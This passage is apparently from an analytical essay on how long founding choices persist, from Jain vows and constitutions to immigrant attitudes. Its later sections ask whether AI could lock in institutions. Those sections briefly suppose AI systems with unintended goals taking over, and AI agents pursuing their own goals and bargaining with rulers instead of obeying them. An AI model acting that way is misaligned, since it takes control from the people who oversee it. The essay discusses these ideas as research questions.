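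| Emperor Wu's meat ban for clergy | About 1,500 years | Moderate: most Tibetan monks went on eating meat | Close | Strong on survival, weak on causes |
| Tsunayoshi's animal laws | Under 30 years for most of them | Strong: they depended on one ruler | Slight: a few protections survived | Strong |
| QWERTY | About 150 years | Moderate: France uses another layout | Slight: Sholes kept designing new ones | Moderate |
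| Stephenson's gauge | About 200 years | Strong: other regions chose other widths | No long-term aim | Strong |
| AI companies' commitments | Rough half-life of seven years | Unclear | Mixed | Weak: nine cases |

Only three rows of the table show something that lasted in a form close to what its founders wanted. Jains and Chinese Buddhist clergy have kept their rules because they keep teaching them and can see whether other members obey. Many state laws, by contrast, last because hardly anyone thinks about them.

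### Attitudes that parents pass on

Researchers often credit parents when an attitude outlives its cause, but parents alone would have to be remarkably reliable. Suppose nine in ten children keep a parent's attitude, and nobody outside the family teaches it. After the 19 or so generations between the Black Death and the 1920s, the share of families that still hold it would be

0.9^19 ≈ 0.14

For half of families to still hold an attitude after centuries, about 96% of children in every generation would have to adopt it. An attitude that lasts that long therefore probably needs neighbours, churches or schools to teach it, as well as parents.

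Immigration shows what happens when families lose that support. In *Culture*, Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019) used a long-running survey of Americans to compare 24 attitudes among people of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican descent. Nobody has surveyed the same families for a century, so they constructed a typical line of descent from immigrants born around 1900 and people born about 25, 50 and 75 years later. They measured how far each generation was from an American norm, which they defined as the average view of fourth-generation Americans of European descent. They counted an attitude as converging if the gap had at least halved.

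By the fourth generation, the gap had at least halved in 81% of cases for attitudes to cooperation, such as whether most people can be trusted. The figure was 67% for family life, 64% for gender roles and 57% for abortion, but only 43% for sexual morality and the role of government. A study of immigrants' children alone would have given a different impression of trust, because the gap had halved in one of the seven groups by the second generation, compared with five by the fourth.

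Giavazzi and colleagues suggest that sharing neighbours' expectations about cooperation helps people more at work and in business than sharing their views on abortion. Parents may also care more about passing on moral and religious views. These explanations fit most of the results, although belief in an afterlife also converged quickly. Groups from countries with stronger family ties converged on fewer attitudes, but seven groups are too few to establish a pattern.

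The exact speeds of convergence are uncertain. The survey included so few early immigrants that the economists had to combine two birth cohorts. Small samples tend to exaggerate the initial gap, so part of the later convergence may not be real. But people whose families assimilated fastest may no longer name an ancestral country, which would make convergence look slower than it was.

Other studies of immigrants' children also suggest that families pass on only part of a historical difference. In *Persistence*, Sevilla found that the plough's standardised effect on women's work was −0.32 between countries but only −0.01 among immigrants' children in the United States. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because individuals differ for more reasons than national averages do. But if the plough did have a lasting effect, something in the home country, such as its laws or job market, probably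 sustained most of it.

### East and West Germans after 1990

Unlike immigrants, most East Germans stayed where they were while the society around them changed after reunification. In *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked Germans whether the state or private forces should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, old people and those who need care. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived longer under communism. The gap was closing, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

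In 1997, East Germans were about 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to favour state support for groups such as the unemployed and the sick than West Germans with similar incomes, education and other characteristics. By 2002 the gap had narrowed by roughly 4 to 6 points, but it has closed much more slowly since. When the survey repeated the questions in 2017, only the gap on unemployment had narrowed significantly further. The gap on support for the sick had fallen by only 1.5 points in 15 years, to 9.8 points. If it keeps falling by the same number of points each year, it will close 98 years after 2017. If it shrinks by a constant proportion instead, it will halve about every 73 years.

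Most of the narrowing between East and West German opinion after 2002 came from younger people replacing older ones, while individuals on average hardly changed their minds. Germans born in the 1990s were more likely to favour the state if their parents had lived in the East, even if they lived in the West themselves. East Germany existed for only 41 years, and its effect on opinion seems likely to last longer than that on most of these questions.

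Some of the gap may have other causes. The two regions already differed before 1949, and many people left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Higher unemployment in the East accounts for perhaps a quarter to a third of the 1997 gap. But these causes don't easily explain why the gap was larger among people who had spent longer under communism.

The difference between East and West Germans is also a matter of degree. According to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, NBER's summary of the 2007 study, most East Germans still held "the Communist view of the state as the central actor". In 2017, 74% of East Germans wanted the state to take the main responsibility for the unemployed, as did 69% of West Germans.

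### Enforcement, switching costs and small communities

A state can enforce a founding choice for as long as its rulers want to. Spain enforced the mita for more than two centuries, but most of Tsunayoshi's animal laws ended soon after his death. Founders get more protection from an enforcer whom later leaders cannot replace, such as the attorneys general who negotiated with OpenAI.

Switching costs can preserve a choice that nobody believes in or enforces, such as QWERTY or a forgotten state law, and they preserve bad choices as well as good ones. But this protection can disappear quickly when everyone agrees to switch together, as the southern railways did in 1886.

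Small committed communities, such as the Jains, have the best record of preserving demanding rules. But they tend to stay small, and the Ajivikas died out despite their strictness.

An adaptable institution can reach many more people, but its founders have less control over what it becomes. Chinese Buddhists compromised by asking more of clergy than of laypeople, as Jains do. This may preserve a strict ideal for longer than asking everyone to meet it, although most followers then don't practise it in full.

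### Stable surroundings

Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, offer a more general theory, based on models from evolutionary anthropology. Old customs are likely to suit children who face the same conditions as their parents, but are more likely to be out of date if conditions keep changing.

In their model, people choose between two actions, and the environment determines which one is better. Traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation, which costs nothing. Everyone else works out the right action for themselves, which takes effort. Let *d* be the chance that a shock resets the environment between generations, and *c* the cost of learning as a share of the benefit from acting correctly. The two strategies do equally well when the share of traditionalists is

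x = (c − d) / (c × (1 − d))

With a learning cost of half the benefit (c = 0.5), 89% of people are traditionalists if the chance of a shock is 10%, but only 33% if it is 40%. At 50% or higher, copying is no longer worthwhile and there are no traditionalists. The share stays below 100% whenever shocks are possible, because traditionalists who mostly copy one another repeat outdated habits.

To test the theory, Giuliano and Nunn used estimates of past temperatures based on evidence such as tree rings and ice cores. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and calculated how much the average temperature varied across those generations. They linked the results to the places where the ancestors of today's populations lived.

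People whose ancestors lived in more variable climates tend to value tradition less. Across 74 countries, a one-standard-deviation increase in ancestral climate variability was associated with a score 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale of the importance of tradition. Among people living in the same country, the difference was only 0.08 points. Customs also changed more where ancestral climates had varied more. A difference of 10 percentage points in the share of women in the labour force in 1970 predicted a difference of 6.6 percentage points in 2012 in the country with the most stable ancestral climate, but almost no difference in the country with the least stable.

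The evidence on individuals is disputed. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the original article with its computer code and found 26 mistakes. For instance, the code counted Native American children under five as not speaking a traditional language, although the 1990 and 2000 censuses did not ask what language they spoke. After they corrected the 14 mistakes they could fix, 9 of the 17 main estimates were no longer statistically significant.

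Giuliano and Nunn (2024) replied to an earlier version of this critique in *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"*. They defended their choices and wrote that their conclusions hold in the alternative samples. The biggest disagreement is over people whose records do not name a metropolitan area. The critics excluded them because Giuliano and Nunn had written that they compare people in the same location. Giuliano and Nunn replied that these people live in rural areas and that excluding them removes 65% of the main Native American sample. They acknowledged that some estimates for Native Americans are much weaker without these people. In the journal version of the critique, Bertoli and colleagues (2026) maintain that several inconsistencies remain.

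Giuliano and Nunn have a good reason to keep rural people in their sample, especially in a study of Native Americans. But their article implied that it compared neighbours, and treating rural areas across the country as one location does not do that. They partly fixed this by separating rural areas by state, and report that the results hold. The critique does not re-test the comparison between countries, which has a different weakness. Climates varied more far from the equator and in what are now richer countries. Giuliano and Nunn controlled for both, but other regional differences could still produce the pattern. The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is moderate at best.

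### Effects that come and go

Changing circumstances can also bring back an effect that seemed to have disappeared. Broadstreet describes research on Greek areas where the German army massacred civilians in the Second World War. Before the Greek debt crisis, there was no sign in car sales that people in those areas disliked Germany more than other Greeks did. When Germany insisted on strict austerity during the crisis, sales of German cars fell more there than in the rest of Greece.

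An effect can even change direction. Ukrainian communities that suffered more in the famine under Stalin were the most opposed to Moscow early in the Second World War and again around the Soviet collapse. But between 1946 and 1958, they were less anti-Russian than other communities. The researchers argue that past repression makes people hostile, but that they hide or suppress their hostility when the government seems able to repress them again.

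In other cases, politicians seem to have made an old event matter again. The Ottomans pillaged Austrian towns during the sieges of Vienna in 1529 and 1683, but this history had no lasting effect on attitudes to Muslims until far-right politicians used it in their campaigns. German areas that had supported the Nazis in 1933 gave more votes to the AfD only after the party moved from conservative economics to nationalism and opposition to immigration.

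The Greek study is better evidence for dormant attitudes than the German pogroms are, because it used newspapers to measure political tension separately from car sales and found that sales responded to the tension. In the Austrian case, if the sieges influenced voters only because modern politicians chose to remind them, those politicians may be more responsible for the effect than anyone in 1683.

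### Patterns and exceptions

Across these cases, the form of a choice often outlasts its content. Norway still has its 1814 constitution, though many of the original rules are gone, and typists still use the QWERTY layout, though their keyboards have no typebars that could jam. Sometimes the content lasts longer. The Digambar Jains' doctrine outlasted their original scriptures, and the Dominican Republic kept its system of rule through one constitution after another. Form seems to last longer when people can change the content without giving up the name, the document or the equipment.

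Unintended effects also have better evidence than intended ones. Dell could compare similar villages on either side of the mita boundary, but no such boundary separates people influenced by the founders of Jainism from otherwise identical people who were not. The pattern may therefore reflect what researchers can measure more than what founders can achieve. Freitas-Groff's study of close referendums supports this interpretation, because campaigners intended those laws to pass and the evidence that the laws lasted is some of the strongest available.

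Persistence also often seems to depend on stable surroundings. Medieval pogroms predicted later antisemitism less well in German cities that grew quickly, and many immigrant families lost their old attitudes within a century. But Jainism outlasted several Indian empires, and QWERTY survived the move from typewriters to computers. The surroundings that mattered may have stayed the same in these two cases, since Jains kept their communities and typists kept their training. Something always stays the same around anything that survives, though, so explaining exceptions this way makes the claim about stable surroundings very hard to disprove. The claim is useful for prediction only if researchers say beforehand which conditions a choice depends on.

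### The distortion from famous survivors

Two rows of the table, on constitutions and close votes, come from nearly complete lists that include the failures. Their half-lives are about 18 and 50 years, whereas the best-known survivors, such as QWERTY, Stephenson's gauge and the Jain vows, have lasted between 150 and 2,500 years. Some of that difference is real, because keyboard layouts and constitutions are different kinds of things. But much of it probably comes from how people choose examples, since few writers looking for a precedent would pick a forgotten case such as a railway gauge from Ohio.

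Famous survivors can also mislead people about why things last. Suppose 100 strict religious movements and 100 lenient ones begin in the same century, and three of each survive. A historian who studies only the three strict survivors will find close communities, demanding vows and devoted teachers, and may conclude that strictness preserved them. But the 97 strict movements that failed had the same features, and lenient movements survived just as often. Explanations for Jainism's survival have this weakness, since nobody has a full list of the ascetic movements that began alongside it.

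Better records cannot fully solve the problem, because movements that failed early may have left none. Researchers can still compare survivors with known failures, such as the Ajivikas. But the records of constitutions and close votes are better guides than the histories of Jainism or QWERTY to how long a new founding choice will last.

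## Whether historical persistence carries over to an AI transition

National constitutions have a half-life of about 19 years, and the effect of a close vote on state law has a half-life of about 50 years. Writers on the AI transition disagree about what such figures imply once AI, rather than people, runs institutions. Some treat history as a lower bound and expect institutions run by AI to last far longer, as Gloor seems to in appealing to the US Constitution. Others see history as evidence against early leverage, because nearly everything that founders set up has changed or disappeared. History may also be poor evidence either way, because AI would preserve or destroy institutions by different mechanisms.

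### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) make the most detailed case for greater durability. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define lock-in as an event that leaves far fewer likely long-run outcomes for some feature of the world whose future had been notably uncertain. Human extinction is one example. Another would be groups of settlers leaving Earth in different directions, if that permanently ended any chance of global coordination.

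They worry most about global value lock-in, in which all powerful actors come to hold a much narrower range of values and are very unlikely to adopt others for at least millions of years.

Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead defines lock-in as a point after which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. This leaves out the important case of a dictator who could free everyone tomorrow but never will, since change is still possible. Finnveden and colleagues' definition includes this dictator, but they acknowledge that it does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's values from the settled views of a society that has thought about its values for centuries.

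"AGI and Lock-In" argues that extreme stability would be feasible, but doesn't claim that it is likely. It puts the probability that a society could stay stable for a trillion years above 50%, leaving aside encounters with aliens.

### Exact copies and loyal agents

Founders have had to leave their wishes in writing, and a text doesn't cover situations they never considered. An AI system could store a much more detailed understanding of the founders' goals and apply it to new cases. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

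Computers can also copy such a system exactly and correct errors by comparing the copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of having a particular digit wrong at each check. If the computer uses the digit that most of three copies share, the result is wrong about once in 3,400 checks. With nine copies, it is wrong about once in 80 million.

This works only if the errors are independent. If some event has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of corrupting every copy at once, the half-life is about 6,900 years, however many copies there are. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies across the Earth and eventually across other planets, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

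An AI might drift from even a perfectly stored goal, because it has to learn about the world, and learning might change its values. An institution could limit this drift by restarting an AI from its original version for each important decision. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their judgements. If some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, the institution could stop them from hearing it, or even end all research in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues are less certain about this part of their case, since they can't show they have identified every source of drift.

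The plan also depends on making AI systems pursue the intended goals, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level AI would be enough and an institution with no serious rivals could accept AI systems that were slow and expensive to check. If developers fail to solve the problem, Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems with unintended goals to take over, rather than humans to carry on as before. That outcome might last just as long, but it would not preserve what any founder wanted.

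### Why past governments did not last

Finnveden and colleagues list four past causes of instability and explain why each might end.

| Cause | Example | Why it might end |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Ageing and death | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese ideology | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop humans ageing |
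| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism spread | Inventions might run out, or one power might be too far ahead for them to matter |
| Rebellion | Soldiers or police join a coup or let it happen | Loyal AI systems could replace soldiers and police |

Removing one cause of a regime's end may not prolong the regime much, because another cause can end it instead. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Suppose a regime faces four independent threats, each with a 1% chance of ending it in any year. Its half-life is about 17 years, and removing three of the threats raises that to only 69. For a half-life of a million years, the combined chance of any remaining threat ending the regime, including threats nobody has thought of, must be less than about 7 in 10 million a year.

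History therefore does not put a lower bound on how long institutions would last after an AI transition. The case that they could last longer rests on engineering, and history is useful mainly for identifying the threats to remove. Institutions could last far longer than any so far if AI removed almost all of these threats, but they could end sooner than they do now if it removed some and created others.

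### From ten years to a million

A regime would not need to be secure for a million years from the start. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for 10 years, uses that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then for another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He gives no odds for each step, but suppose they are 95%. Getting past a million years takes 17 steps, and the chance of completing all of them is

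0.95^17 ≈ 0.42

If a regime's chance of surviving each decade stayed at 95%, its half-life would be only about 135 years. The longer estimate comes from assuming that the yearly risk halves at every step. For constitutions, the average yearly risk fell by only about a fifth between the first 18 years and the next 32.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may have already started such a process. Their Constitution helped liberal values survive and gain power for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligent AI and builds AI-enforced institutions on those values, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they would have preferred. But nobody in 1787 could have foreseen a race to build AI. Judges and politicians have also changed what the founders' values mean in practice, so the people who designed the AI would have to decide which version to preserve.

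He also estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of the fall to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. If the future started out equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, a fall of a third would mean that this century's events had shifted the odds to about 79 to 21 in favor of one of those outcomes.

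The estimate is a personal judgement rather than a calculation from data. It also describes how much events will settle, which is different from how much anyone can influence them. A decisive contest between great powers might reduce the variance by a third even if no donor or researcher could have changed the result.

### Importance without influence

Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, made this distinction early. Electricity and the steam engine transformed the world, but it is hard to think of anything their early developers could have done with a lasting and foreseeably good effect. His example was an Englishman in 1780 trying to make industrialisation go well, in much the same position as Baumann's altruist in 1700. Garfinkel also thought very few choices outside the major religions had lasted hundreds of years. That goes too far, given the mita's effects in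 Peru and Stephenson's railway gauge. But he was looking especially for cases where people could have predicted which choice would be good, and neither of these qualifies.

In later posts on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name bgarfinkel, he argued that no generation really chooses the future while competition is strong or society drifts at random. Nobody decided that farming would lead to large states, widespread slavery and stricter hierarchies. A commenter countered that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in southern China for centuries, although the two have similar climates and crops. Garfinkel agreed that such differences can last and matter, but thought technological and economic change had mattered more over long periods. If he is right, the values people teach an AI may matter less in the long run than what the technology makes profitable.

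Early choices may also be less special than the argument for early leverage implies. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill claims to find a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity", which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. Australia's railway gauges fit this pattern, since they became far more expensive to unify as the networks grew. But Norwegians have kept rewriting their constitution for two centuries, and Freitas-Groff found that routine votes in long-established American states had effects that lasted for decades.

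### Faster change and competition

AI might make existing institutions end sooner. Giuliano and Nunn's theory implies that people rely less on tradition when their surroundings keep changing. If AI brought a century's worth of upheaval every ten years, and the same amount of upheaval still ended the same share of constitutions, their half-life would fall from 19 years to about two.

Finnveden and colleagues also expect turmoil, but they think it gives leaders a reason to build much more stable institutions, since they might otherwise lose power or even die in the upheaval. Both effects could occur. Many present institutions might collapse before anyone built a stable one, and whoever was in charge after the collapse would then make the choices that lasted.

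Competition is harder to remove than ageing or natural disasters. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of the argument. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), gives three reasons why competition between societies might nevertheless stop causing change:

- A lead of a few months in AI could become the equivalent of several centuries of technological progress, which would let one power win outright.
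- The major powers could agree to divide up the galaxy.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Any of these could happen, but there is little historical support for the last one. MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers developed new weapons. He argues that this pattern could end once there are no more major technologies to invent.

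Competition could also produce a lasting result that nobody chose. Karnofsky describes a possible future in which the hardest-working and most aggressive digital beings take over most of the galaxy and do little except compete for resources. Such a future might involve a great deal of suffering, and better founding documents would do little to prevent it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, he points out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change. Software can also last indefinitely, he notes, but it "consistently rots". One reply is that new people keep joining firms and nations, and programmers keep editing software. An untouched copy of an old program stays identical to the original, though it usually becomes less useful because the computers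 and programs around it have changed.

This reply answers only part of Hanson's objection. An institution that keeps restarting its AI systems might preserve its goals but become worse at dealing with a changing world. It could avoid this by preventing the world from changing, but only if it were powerful enough.

### Whether one power could dominate

Finnveden and colleagues do assume that much power. Their strongest claims concern a "dominant institution", one with uncontested military and economic superiority. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object that no such institution has ever existed, so the main question is how one could arise. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights make that harder. They also see no reason why groups that disagree would accept a permanent bargain enforced by AI when they could use shorter-term contracts and laws. AI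 agents might also have their own goals and bargain with rulers instead of obeying them.

They also doubt that an early lead in resources would last. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor US Steel dominates world markets today.

Their objection weakens the case for expecting a single dominant institution, particularly if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. But the lack of such an institution so far is only modest evidence about a world with AGI, because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, a world government has not been technologically feasible for very long. Goldstein and Salib's confidence in liberal institutions is also an extrapolation from a few centuries of history.

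Some routes to lock-in do not need one dominant power and would require much less central control. MacAskill suggests that two countries could build their military and police AI systems to obey a treaty between them. People might also edit their own minds so that they could never give up a religion or political loyalty, or design new minds that shared the moral views of their time. Rivals could still disrupt any of these arrangements.

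### The limits of extrapolation

No historical dataset could establish that an institution will last a million years. Suppose researchers observe many institutions for a combined total of *N* years and see no failures. If the hazard rate is constant, they can be 95% confident only that

h < 3 / N

If 200 countries had each adopted a constitution in 1789 and kept it ever since, those constitutions would have lasted a combined total of about 47,000 years. That would show a half-life of at least 11,000 years. Showing a half-life of a million years would take a combined total of about 4.3 million years without a failure. In reality, governments had replaced or suspended 600 constitutions by 2007.

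A claim about the next million years must therefore depend on an argument about mechanisms, such as error correction. The chance that this argument is wrong can matter much more than the predicted failure rate. If there is a 10% chance that an institution's design has an unnoticed fatal flaw, we can be at most 90% confident that it will last, however low we calculate the risk from copying errors to be.

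History is therefore weak evidence about what happens once AI can preserve values. It is still useful for the period before that, because a choice made today has to survive until then. The table shows the chance of surviving 10 or 30 years at three half-lives taken from human institutions, assuming constant hazard rates.

| Type of choice | Half-life | Chance after 10 years | Chance after 30 years |
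|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' commitments | 7 years | 37% | 5% |
| National constitutions | 19 years | 69% | 33% |
| Effect of a close vote on state law | 50 years | 87% | 66% |

The row for AI companies covers only nine commitments, but it shows why the date of the transition matters. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid, self-reinforcing AI progress) starting within ten years at more than one in three. If it starts that soon, some of today's commitments may still be in place. If it takes 30 years, people who act shortly beforehand will probably have more influence than those who act now.

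Karnofsky's reason to expect lock-in eventually is that a society open to change can lock itself in later, but one that locks itself in may never reopen. If the chance of lock-in were 0.1% a year, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63%. This is a good argument that lock-in is likely over a long enough period, but a poor argument for acting early, because the effects of most choices made today would have faded long before lock-in happened.

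### Whether the right choice would last

Greater durability would preserve harmful choices as well as good ones. Norway's 1814 constitution barred Jews from the country, and an AI that enforced it exactly as its drafters understood it might still be keeping them out.

Suppose a founder has a 60% chance of making a choice that prevents 100 units of suffering a year, and a 40% chance of making one that causes 100 units a year. The expected benefit is

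0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 units a year

Making the choice last ten times as long multiplies the expected benefit by ten. But if the founder has only a 50% chance of being right, the expected benefit is zero however long the choice lasts. And if the chance is 60% but a mistake would cause 200 units of suffering a year instead of 100, the expected result is a net 20 units of suffering a year, and the expected total grows the longer the choice lasts.

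Founders often misjudge which choice is right. Spain's limits on large estates in Peru's mita districts, which looked protective, seem to have left later villagers with fewer roads. People who grow up with the results of a mistake may not notice it either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill said that if the Nazis had won the Second World War, people today would be congratulating themselves on their moral progress. He concluded that nobody should lock in present Western values.

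One response is to preserve the ability to change course. MacAskill, quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), prefers open-minded values if lock-in is coming anyway, but thinks removing the risk altogether would be even better. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect this kind of reflection could itself cause lock-in. Voting is also a weak safeguard for beings who can't vote, including animals and perhaps digital minds.

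Goldstein and Salib think a good future is possible even if values stay fixed, because well-governed markets can satisfy people's preferences even when they are selfish. They acknowledge that this is less reassuring if welfare depends on something other than preferences, such as pleasure. It also offers little reassurance about animals, which cannot buy anything. Markets already satisfy people's preference for cheap meat by keeping billions of animals in factory farms. Goldstein and Salib would give legal rights to AI systems that have their own goals, and those rights could protect some digital minds.

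The methods for keeping an institution stable could also cause suffering. Finnveden and colleagues note that AI systems might matter morally, and that it would be seriously wrong to constantly test and reset human minds the way these methods would test and reset AI systems. They leave open whether an institution that treated AI systems this way would be a moral catastrophe.

MacAskill thinks that people who seize global power are more likely than average to be sadistic and might torture their enemies for entertainment. We don't need a complete theory of welfare to see that such a ruler should not gain permanent power. It is much harder to know which rules for digital minds would still reduce suffering thousands of years from now.
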